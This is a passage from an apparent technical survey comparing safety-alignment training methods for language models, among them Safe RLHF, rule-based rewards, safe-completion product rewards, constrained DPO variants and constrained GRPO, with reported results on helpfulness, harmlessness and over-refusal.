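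HC-RLHF also seemed to improve helpfulness. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's Llama policy more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 times and less helpful 30 times. A more pessimistic limit alone can't explain this, so other differences in training probably contributed. Among these methods, RAD gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off, since three of its weightings reduced helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF.

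RePO adds little computation, because it needs the same networks as Safe RLHF and only adds a step that sorts each batch. The fixed penalty removes the updates to λ, but finding a good weight may take several training runs. HC-RLHF needs fresh test prompts and may return no policy after a full training run. If a developer reuses the same test prompts and retrains until a policy passes, the stated confidence no longer holds.

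RAD ran on two graphics processors, while Safe RLHF needed four, because RAD used a simpler training algorithm, REINFORCE, which doesn't need PPO's additional networks for predicting future scores. A limit on average cost could use the same algorithm. The focus on rare harms requires estimates of the worst tenth of responses, which are noisy because a batch of 64 contains only about six of them. For their later method of choosing among sampled responses, Chittepu and colleagues returned to a limit on average cost, which let them find the penalty weight with a simple one-dimensional search.

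## Other ways to use separate safety judgements

Safe RLHF collects separate labels for harm and then enforces a cost limit through reinforcement learning. Developers can use such labels without the limit. DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all scored safety and helpfulness separately, then merged the scores into one reward by a fixed rule. Other researchers use the safety judgements without reinforcement learning, either to relabel training examples or to choose among finished responses.

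### Adding scores and switching between them

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. A rater received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had. They trained a rule model on these records to predict violations, and a separate preference model to predict which responses people liked best. The reward for reinforcement learning was the preference score plus the average score across the rules, both rescaled to vary by a similar amount. It also included terms for valid and concise replies.

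Sparrow could also write eight candidate replies and pick the one with the highest combined score. This score was the candidate's preference score, mapped to between 0 and 1, multiplied by the geometric mean of its probabilities of following each rule. A near-certain violation lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. If a reply is certain to follow 22 rules but has a 1 per cent chance of following the last, its ordinary average is 0.96 and its geometric mean is 0.82.

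Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made the replies more popular but also increased violations. Sparrow did not improve on five rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected fewer labels for these rules, partly to protect the raters' well-being. They suspected that the preference model also contributed, because many of the raters who supplied its data had never done the rule task and may have unknowingly picked replies that broke rules.

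*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and switched between their scores instead of adding them. Meta used two models because it expected a single model to have difficulty with both. The safety model was only slightly better at judging safety than the helpfulness model, which Meta had also trained on some safety data. When people had judged one response significantly better on safety, the safety model matched their choice 94 per cent of the time and the helpfulness model 90 per cent. On equally clear helpfulness comparisons, the figures were 65 per cent for the safety model and 81 per cent for the helpfulness model.

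During reinforcement learning, a response's reward was its safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was its helpfulness score. In Meta's tests, 89 per cent of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses. If that rate held for untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe responses to them would have been scored on helpfulness alone. The reward also changes abruptly at the threshold. For an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward, before a final rescaling, of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14 and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16.

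Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, returned to a sum but used very few human safety labels. In one of their experiments at OpenAI, people ranking responses about self-harm had favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. The researchers instead had a language model answer narrow questions about each response, such as whether it apologises or criticises the user. They added the answers to the score R from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

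total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most φs are the probability that the answer to a single question is yes. The researchers generated responses that a written policy could rank, then fitted the weights so that the total reward reproduced that ranking. For a dangerous request, a brief, polite refusal should rank above a judgemental one, and both should rank above compliance. This replaces a hand-picked penalty, but the weights still depend on the scale of the scores from the helpfulness model used.

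Their policy scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety preferences. A policy trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so most of the gap came from over-refusal by the policy trained on human preferences. The method needs a capable grader, since accuracy on the questions ranged from 44 per cent for the smallest model to 94 per cent for the largest.

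### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt as

reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has an s of 1, a severe or definite violation has an s of 0, and minor violations fall in between. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

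Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of common methods but not practical instructions. The scores below are invented, and the last two columns show two possible sums.

| Response | h | s | h × s | h + s | 2h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Broad overview | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Overview with some practical detail | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
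| Refusal without explanation | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The overview ranks first under both the product and the equally weighted sum. Doubling the weight on helpfulness puts the instructions first under the sum, but it would double every product and leave their order unchanged. A product therefore needs no weight, which is useful when the scales are arbitrary. It does need a meaningful zero on both scales, because adding a constant to either score can change the order of the products. A sum needs a weight but no meaningful zero, because adding a constant to either score changes every sum by the same amount.

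The product can be more lenient than the equal sum. In the table, the product ranks the overview with practical detail above the bare refusal, while the sum ranks the overview below it. Under the product, a severe violation also scores no worse than a useless reply. If a detailed answer has an h of 0.9 and a 40 per cent chance of passing as safe, its expected reward is 0.36, more than the 0.3 a policy might get for a refusal with decent alternatives. A cost model can penalise a severely harmful response much more heavily.

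The product also sets no explicit limit on how unsafe the policy can be. Lowering s from 1 to 0.9 increases the product whenever h rises by more than about 11 per cent, regardless of how safe the policy is overall.

Because s measures compliance with a written policy, OpenAI can change what counts as unsafe by editing the text, as it did for this method. The old policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse any request that resembled one for advice or instructions. Under the new policy, a response is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. A written policy keeps labellers from each applying their own idea of harm, but if OpenAI overlooked a harm when writing it, a response that causes that harm can still get a perfect safety score.

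### Safe-completions and refusal training

OpenAI calls this method safe-completion training. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which made them sensitive to wording. One of them, o3, gave full technical details when asked about setting off pyrotechnics remotely, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe completion and one with refusal training. Outside reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They scored the safe-completion model 0.90 for safety and the refusal-trained model 0.87. The safe-completion model was more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons, less helpful in 30 per cent, and tied in the rest. It also gave a third fewer responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. However, an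 automatic grader rated it slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

The difference between GPT-5 and o3 was similar for both safety (0.90 against 0.85) and helpfulness (56 per cent against 32 per cent), but those models differ in many other ways.

This is good evidence that safe-completion training beats refusal training. It provides little evidence about whether a product reward beats a sum or a cost limit, because the baseline used neither. The two methods also differed before reinforcement learning, when the safe-completion model was trained on examples of full answers, partial answers and refusals with alternatives. That training may account for much of its gain in helpfulness. Researchers have tried a product reward in simulated driving, but comparing it with the other rules in chatbots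 would require the same examples and graders for each rule.

The paper describes GPT-5, and OpenAI may train its later models differently. For Anthropic's approach, Yuan and colleagues cite the February 2025 system card of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful. They interpret this as balancing compliance and helpfulness without an explicit formula.

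### Combined rewards in 2026

Papers from 2026 still use various rules. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds weighted scores for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a base safety score. After testing several sets of weights, it uses equal ones, which gave the best safety on two benchmarks of adversarial prompts.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) adds a safety score to a score for complying with sensitive but answerable prompts, and multiplies the whole reward by zero if the response invents a safety rule. On a sensitive prompt, a safe response earns 0.5 for safety and a compliant one earns 1 for compliance, so before penalties an unsafe answer earns 1 and a safe refusal earns 0.5. This may be a reasonable defence against over-refusal if such prompts rarely lead to unsafe answers.

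A third design avoids weights by sorting responses into tiers. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives −1 for an unsafe response, 1.25 for a safe one and 2.5 for one that is both safe and friendly. An unsafe response always scores lowest, but friendly responses can still offset unsafe ones in a policy's average score. A policy that is safe and friendly 64 per cent of the time and unsafe 36 per cent of the time averages about 1.25, the same as one that is always safe but never friendly.

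### Learning directly from pairs

All these rewards need reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes new responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a stored set of response pairs. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also makes it possible to calculate a penalty weight in advance. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward that a policy π maximises:

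R = β × ln(π / π₀) + β × ln Z

where π₀ is the starting model. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

DPO loss = −ln σ(β × ln(π/π₀ for the better response) − β × ln(π/π₀ for the worse response))

Training lowers this loss by making the better response more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. But the formula uses only one ranking of each pair, and a developer who labels task performance and safety separately has two rankings.

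Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the same constrained problem as Safe RLHF. Their method, C-DPO, works as follows:

1. A reward model and a cost model score every stored response.
2. The algorithm labels each pair again, according to R − λC.
3. DPO trains a policy on the new labels.
4. The algorithm estimates the policy's average cost, adjusts λ and returns to step 2.

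At the end, the developer keeps the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit. The second step can change which response in a pair is likely to win. Suppose response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, while B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.2, their combined scores are 2.2 and 1.2, and A wins with a probability of 73 per cent. With λ at 1, the scores are −1 and 2, and B wins with a probability of 95 per cent.

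Liu and colleagues tested policies based on Llama-2-7B, with a cost limit of zero, and compared them with the policy from Safe RLHF's first round.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |

C-DPO with λ at 0.4 met the safety cost limit and earned far more reward than Safe RLHF. Much of that difference arose because the Safe RLHF policy went far below the limit. The C-DPO policy with λ at 1 had a safety cost closer to Safe RLHF's and still earned 2.5 points more reward, but Safe RLHF started from an older model.

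C-DPO saves computation, since it ran on a single graphics processor, but it still needs a reward model and a cost model. It also limits only the average cost across responses. With λ at 0.4, the costs had an average of −0.58 and a spread of 16.7. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the responses would have had costs above zero, which means they were harmful.

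### Reordering pairs by their safety labels

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not need a reward model or a cost model. It starts from the stricter problem that Dai and colleagues set aside, in which every response must have a cost of zero or less. It treats unsafe responses as having a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy never gives them. The method needs only a helpfulness ranking for each pair of responses and a safe/unsafe label for each response.

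| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keep the order |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap the order |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop the pair |

Ordinary DPO then trains on the result, with a margin added for pairs that have one safe and one unsafe response. The loss subtracts this margin from the gap between the two responses, so training pushes them further apart. Kim and colleagues proved that the margin does not change the best possible policy. In practice, a margin of 50 made the policy less helpful, and they used 10.

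Swapping improves safety more than filtering. When filtering alone was used to remove the pairs whose more helpful response was unsafe, a cost model classed 50.5 per cent of the resulting policy's responses as harmless. SafeDPO raised this to 97 per cent, and the share stayed above 95 per cent for models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The evaluation used a cost model that Safe RLHF had not trained against, because Safe RLHF scored far better than the alternatives only when the judges closely resembled its own reward and cost models.

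Five people also judged responses to 100 questions. They rated 94.3 per cent of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 93.2 per cent for Safe RLHF, and about half of each method's responses helpful. These differences are too small to show that either method is better, but matching Safe RLHF is a good result for a much simpler method.

The methods differed more on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming. SafeDPO gave no harmful responses to the harmful prompts, while 15.5 per cent of Safe RLHF's were harmful. But SafeDPO wholly or partly refused 12.4 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2 per cent for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SafeDPO's stricter constraint. Without a cost model, a developer has no obvious way to relax that constraint slightly, since the reordering always ranks safe responses above unsafe ones,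 even with no margin.

Only the ideal policy is guaranteed to give unsafe responses zero probability. A real network gives every response some probability and learns only from the stored pairs. SafeDPO also does not account for degrees of harm, so it learns nothing from a pair in which both responses are unsafe, whereas a cost model trained on harm rankings does. Both responses were unsafe in 44 per cent of the pairs in Safe RLHF's first round.

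Dropping those pairs may still be wise. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tried a similar rule that keeps them and treats the less harmful response as the winner. It did worse than SafeDPO on models with eight billion parameters, with an average cost of 0.4 compared with −6.4, according to the same cost model. Training on a pair of unsafe responses still makes one of them more likely relative to the other, which could explain the gap. However, the teams used different starting models and fine-tuning data, and SafeDPO had its margin.

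### Merging separately trained models

Liang and colleagues' main method keeps the two judgements apart until training is over. They use DPO to train four copies of a model, which learn to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. The last two use the same harmlessness data with the labels in opposite orders. Subtracting the harmful copy's internal weights from the harmless copy's gives a "preference vector" for harmlessness, and the other two copies give one for helpfulness. The final model is

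starting model + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector

A developer can change a and b in seconds without further training. With both set to 1, the merged model refused 10 per cent of harmless factual questions and took four hours to train. Safe RLHF refused 21 per cent and took 19 hours. When people ranked responses from four methods, they placed the merged model's above a competitor's 78 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 52 per cent for harmlessness, compared with 32 and 55 per cent for Safe RLHF.

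The method makes it easy to explore trade-offs, but the values of a and b don't correspond to specific amounts of harm. A developer therefore has to try different values and measure the results, as with a fixed penalty weight. Anyone who can adjust b can also make it negative, and Liang and colleagues found that this makes the model more harmful.

### Choosing responses without retraining

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, which Chittepu and colleagues proposed in July 2026, leaves the language model unchanged. It has the same objective as Safe RLHF. The developer trains a reward model and a cost model, samples 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and uses these samples to calculate the λ that just meets the limit.

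In use, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest reward minus weighted cost, R − λC. If λ is 0.6, a response with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3 scores 3.2 and ranks below one with a reward of 4 and a cost of −2, which scores 5.2. Pandit and colleagues had earlier chosen among ten responses in a similar way, but set the penalty weight by hand.

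Chittepu and colleagues say that the calculated λ corresponds directly to the solution of the constrained problem when the program chooses among complete responses. Even then, the match is approximate, because the solution samples responses with weighted probabilities, while the program always picks the highest-scoring one. In their tests, the average cost still ended close to the limit.

The same score can guide a model word by word, which avoids generating many full responses, but the theory no longer applies. Two of the three word-by-word methods tested made the model less helpful than it had been before any safety measures. One scored unfinished text with a reward model trained on complete responses, and the other assumed that the opening of a good response is itself good. The third method worked best, using a network trained to predict the final score from an unfinished response.

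Choosing among complete responses produced more helpful answers than SafeDPO and about equally harmless ones, according to separate reward and cost models, but Safe RLHF still had the best balance. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, changing λ made almost no difference to helpfulness or harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its ratings for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, so it seems to have been rating general quality. Alternatively, λ may have changed the learned scores more than it changed anything a different judge would notice. Human ratings at several values of λ would help decide between these explanations.

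A developer can tighten or relax the limit without retraining anything, which is useful when safety requirements change often. But the method can only select from responses the model writes, so if the model writes 20 responses to a prompt and all of them are harmful, the user will still receive one.

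## Experiments comparing cost limits with combined rewards

In theory, a language model trained with a KL penalty ends up the same whether its developer sets a cost limit or combines reward and cost using the matching fixed weight. Real training is shorter and noisier than the theory assumes, so several teams have compared the two methods directly. Most of their experiments changed more than one thing at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the limit contributed.

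### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues trained seven policies to maximise R − νC, the reward minus a weighted cost, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but those policies improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF's adjustable penalty.

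Testing intermediate weights probably wouldn't close this gap. A weight of 1.5 should give a result between those for 1 and 2, and Safe RLHF did better than both.

Longer training might close the gap between the fixed-weight policies and Safe RLHF. If every policy had reached the best solution for its own objective, some fixed weight would have matched Safe RLHF on the learned scores, so the fixed-weight policies may have stopped short of their best solutions. But GPT-4 judged the responses, and its judgments can differ from the learned scores. If that difference explains the gap, longer training could widen it, because the policies would have more time to exploit errors in the reward and cost models.

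The combined scores may also have differed in scale. Safe RLHF divides R − λC by 1 + λ, but the formula for the fixed-weight policies omits this division. If Dai and colleagues followed that formula exactly, the policy with a weight of 1 received scores twice as large as Safe RLHF's at λ = 1, so a KL penalty of the same size would have restrained it only half as much.

It is also unclear how much the limit mattered. Liu and colleagues, who developed C-DPO, later measured the first-round policy's average cost at −11.64, far below the limit of zero. At that point a cost limit no longer affects the best policy, so the results may reflect a penalty that starts at 1 and then fades more than they reflect the limit. Researchers could test this by recording the values of λ during a Safe RLHF run and training a second policy with the same sequence of values but no limit.

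A fixed weight can reach a safety target, or come close, if someone calculates it first, as Huang and colleagues did for the same starting model.

### One overall preference

Dai and colleagues also compared Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF. They asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference within each pair of first-round responses, then trained a policy with PPO on the resulting reward model. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

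This comparison comes closest to the choice many developers face, but it changed the labels and the training objective together. The crowdworkers answered a different question, they no longer marked each response as safe or unsafe, and training had no adjustable penalty. Any of these changes could explain the result, and so could the crowdworkers' priorities. If they usually preferred a useful answer to a safe one, the single reward model learned that preference correctly and the policy followed it.

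One could isolate the effect of the labels by comparing the single-preference policy with policies trained on separate scores combined using a fixed weight. Both would maximise a single fixed reward, and only the source of that reward would differ. Model size also matters, since Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models handled a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data better.

Collecting a single overall preference also fixes the balance between task performance and safety in the labels, so a developer who wants a different balance has to collect new labels or change the mix of training data.

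### More requirements, fewer good weights

Finding one weight by trial and error is feasible, but the search grows quickly when a system has several requirements. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth at the games company Ubisoft, where developers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. Their agent had to reach a goal in an arena while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time.

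They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent with every combination.

| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

This decline is partly due to the number of requirements, but the second requirement was also much harder than the first. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a goal, and all seven weights met that requirement. The second was harder because lava often lies on the shortest route. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would reduce the number of runs.

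The alternative was to limit how often the agent could break each rule, for example to one step in a hundred, and to enforce each limit with a separate multiplier. The method worked with any one of five requirements. With all five together, the agent met every limit but failed the task entirely.

Roy and colleagues scale the reward weight and the cost multipliers so that they add up to one. This keeps updates stable, but leaves almost no weight on the main task while several limits are broken. As a result, the agent settled into harmless but useless behaviour and could not improve without breaking a limit on the way. Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ also shrinks the weight on reward as the penalty grows, so a chatbot that starts out very harmful could get stuck refusing requests.

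With a sixth requirement, that it reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes, the agent met all the limits and did the task. It learned faster still when the multiplier for this requirement could also raise the weight on the main reward, which gives credit for partial progress.

The comparison favours limits, though it was not entirely even. The agents with five or six requirements trained for 10 million steps each, while those in the grid search trained for 3 million and had no extra requirement to succeed at the task. But the largest search used over a billion steps without finding an agent that worked, so even a limit that needs some adjustment can take far less training than a search.

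A fixed cost multiplier that works for one task may fail on another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and reported the largest that left an agent with more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised reward. It was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 for a simulated car and a running cheetah, and 30 for two other robots. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), a controller with learned multipliers broke its temperature constraints less often than controllers with small or large fixed ones.

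The same difficulty appears with language-model agents, which may have limits on safety, tool use and response length at once. *CAPO* (2026) reports that retuning fixed weights often replaces one violation with another, and that agents trained with fixed penalties did not stay within their limits across different kinds of task. Safe RLHF has only one cost, so it has the least to gain from avoiding a search for weights.

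### How GRPO can distort a penalty

Most of the experiments so far used PPO or similar algorithms, which train an extra network to predict future scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common for language models, doesn't need one. The policy makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm standardises their scores within the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

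Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that standardising causes a problem when the penalty is adjustable. If the algorithm merges reward and cost into one score before standardising, the standard deviation depends on the penalty weight λ. Raising λ spreads out the merged scores, so the algorithm divides both the reward and the cost by a larger number.

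Their remedy is to standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them. For an invented group of driving attempts, the table compares the weights that the standardised reward and cost end up with under this method and when they are combined first. Half the attempts break a rule, so the cost has a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is unrelated to the cost.

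| Chosen weights (reward, cost) | Merging first | Standardising first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.62, 0.78 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.20, 0.98 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.05, 1.00 | 0.2, 0.8 |

When the reward and cost are merged first, quadrupling the weight on cost from 0.2 to 0.8 increases its influence by only 28 per cent, while the reward loses more than 90 per cent of its influence. The cost scores vary more than the reward scores, so the cost dominates from the start, whatever weight the designer chose.

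Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that standardising first means training no longer optimises exactly the original combination of reward and cost. If one attempt in 16 breaks the rule, its standardised cost is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each violating attempt when half of them do. A rare violation therefore gets a much larger correction than a common one. That may be desirable for safety, but it means λ is no longer a fixed penalty per violation.

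The first experiment tested both versions in a small grid with lava and a limited battery, and allowed violations 1 per cent of the time. When the algorithm merged first, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When it standardised first, results varied less between training runs, and violations rose towards the 1 per cent limit.

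### Driving with limits, weights and a product

Girgis and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan car journeys in the NAVSIM driving benchmark. The benchmark scores each scene by multiplying pass-or-fail marks for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, going in the right direction and obeying traffic lights by an average score for softer qualities, such as progress and comfort. One failed mark makes the overall score zero.

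The constrained policies maximised the softer qualities while limiting failures on each of the first three marks to 1 per cent. Other policies were trained on the overall score or a weighted sum. The first stage of testing uses real scenes, and the second uses synthetic ones that require the car to correct its course. Progress is measured relative to a rule-based planner that has privileged information and scores 1.

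| Training method | Overall score, stages 1 and 2 | Progress, stages 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651, 0.444 | 0.836, 0.878 |
| GRPO, product reward | 0.612, 0.381 | 0.944, 0.979 |
| GRPO, equal weights, merging first | 0.445, 0.347 | 0.968, 0.986 |
| GRPO, informed weights, standardising first | 0.623, 0.385 | 0.890, 0.944 |
| PPO, product reward | 0.589, 0.415 | 0.862, 0.908 |
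| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737, 0.536 | 0.721, 0.767 |
| Constrained GRPO, merging first | 0.743, 0.436 | 0.868, 0.939 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 0.774, 0.516 | 0.796, 0.863 |

Policies with limits had the best overall scores in both stages, except that constrained GRPO with merging scored slightly below the starting model in stage 2. The choice between a limit and a combined reward mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With PPO, replacing the product reward with limits raised the stage 1 score from 0.589 to 0.737. Standardising first added less, and PPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't standardise first, did best in stage 2.

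The product reward failed even though it was identical to the score used in the test and so expressed the goal perfectly. A better optimiser would have done well with it. Girgis and colleagues attribute the failure to the zeros. A plan that leaves the road by a few centimetres scores zero, just like one that causes a crash, so the policy gets little guidance on how to improve. Limits with separate costs still reward partial improvements. The product reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5 gives partial credit for minor violations, which should make this problem less severe.

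The weighted sums were a weak test of fixed weights. The researchers tried only two sets, one with equal weights and one that put 80 per cent of the weight on staying on the drivable area, where the starting model did worst. After training with the second set, even with standardising first, the car stayed on the drivable area in 76.5 per cent of stage 1 scenes, down from 78.9 per cent before training. Constrained GRPO reached 92.8 per cent. Getting worse at what the reward mostly measures is odd, and suggests that something other than the choice of weights went wrong. A proper search might have found weights that matched Constrained GRPO.

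The limits also slowed the cars down. With constrained GRPO and standardising first, progress was 0.796 in stage 1, compared with 0.836 before training and 0.968 with equal weights. Progress fell furthest with PPO-Lagrangian, to 0.721. Some of that loss was necessary to keep the cars on the road, and the overall score already takes progress into account. But someone who cared more about journey time could reasonably prefer a different balance.

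All these costs came from the simulator's own rules, so the experiment says nothing about limits on a cost learned from people's judgements.

### Shorter answers to mathematics problems

The same study also tests language models, again with programmed scores. The models solved school mathematics problems, and the main reward was for brevity. Correct answers, the right format and whole-number results were requirements with limits. The comparison method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately and does not use limits with adjustable multipliers.

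| Model size | GDPO, correct answers | PPO-Lagrangian, correct answers | Constrained GRPO, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 60.4% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 64.2% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 89.1% | 88.7% |

The version of Constrained GRPO that standardises first beat GDPO at every size, but at seven billion parameters it was level with PPO-Lagrangian, which had been far behind on the smaller models. GDPO's largest model also wrote answers half as long, about 127 tokens instead of 257. Its answers were shorter but less often correct, which is bad for a mathematics tutor but doesn't show that it optimised its reward poorly. The constrained methods did better on correctness partly because the researchers had set a stronger requirement for it.

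### When the cost is learned

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a robot arm trained with a learned cost. A neural network trained on simulated runs with and without collisions predicts the probability that each movement will touch an obstacle. The policy trains inside a learned video simulator, and a multiplier adjusts the penalty to keep predicted contact below a limit. Learning the cost from labels brings this a step closer to Safe RLHF, although the labels came from the physics simulator rather than human judgement.

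On one task, the researchers varied the penalty's starting weight. They also tried a version that never adjusted it.

| Starting weight | Adjusted during training? | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | Yes | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | Yes | 36% | 26% |
| 0.3 | No | 68% | 46% |

Adjusting the weight made almost no difference to the share of runs that succeeded without a collision, which was 48 per cent with adjustment and 46 per cent without. It did make the arm more cautious, reducing the share of runs that succeeded despite a collision from 22 per cent to 12 per cent. The choice of starting weight mattered far more than the adjustment. Someone still had to search for that weight, although an adjustable penalty is supposed to make the search unnecessary.

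This is probably because training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates. The finished policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, against a limit of 0.2, and at that cost each update would lower the weight by about 0.005. Moving from 0.3 to the better value of 0.2 would take about 20 updates, and by then the policy might have settled into different behaviour. Fine-tuning a language model can be similarly brief, so a good starting value for λ may matter there too.

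Pandit and colleagues found, using Safe RLHF's own cost model, that a fixed penalty applied only above the limit can also work better than an adjustable one. Theirs is one of the few tests on language models that kept the limit and changed only how training enforced it. Human evaluators preferred their complete system in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but that system also included a new cost model.

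### Reruns on newer language models

Liang and colleagues ran the broadest independent rerun of Safe RLHF. They used it to train three newer models and compared it with their own method, preference vectors, and with Reward Soup, a 2023 method. Reward Soup trains one policy to be helpful and another to be harmless, each with its own reward model, then averages the two policies' weights. It scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately but has no cost limit.

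The table gives the learned scores, with the sign of the cost reversed so that higher is better in every column, and GPT-4o's ratings.

| Starting model | Method | Learned helpfulness | Learned harmlessness | GPT-4o, helpfulness | GPT-4o, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reward Soup | 0.46 | 4.76 | 5.55 | 8.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 |
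| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 5.81 | 8.60 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe RLHF | −3.69 | 1.69 | 3.40 | 8.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward Soup | −1.81 | 2.90 | 4.90 | 8.70 |

Reward Soup matched or beat Safe RLHF on most measures. On Mistral it did better on all four measures, and people also ranked its responses slightly higher for both qualities. It refused 18.9 per cent of harmless factual questions, slightly fewer than Safe RLHF, but it took 31 hours to train, over 50 per cent longer than Safe RLHF.

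Preference vectors were more helpful than Safe RLHF on all three models, as measured by both the learned scores and GPT-4o. Safe RLHF was more harmless in four of the six comparisons, so the two methods seem to balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently.

Liang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so their results call for some caution. They kept most of the original training settings, which may not suit other models. Safe RLHF's very low helpfulness on Mistral looks like a run that went wrong, and a team trying to get the best from the method would probably have tuned it further. Liang and colleagues also did not train a policy with a fixed weight, so their rerun doesn't check the original comparison with seven weights.

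Other reruns gave mixed results. SafeDPO roughly matched Safe RLHF in human ratings, while Safe RLHF did better in the 2026 tests by Chittepu and colleagues. Safe RLHF therefore remains a respectable baseline, but it doesn't reliably beat simpler methods.

### Models that reason before answering

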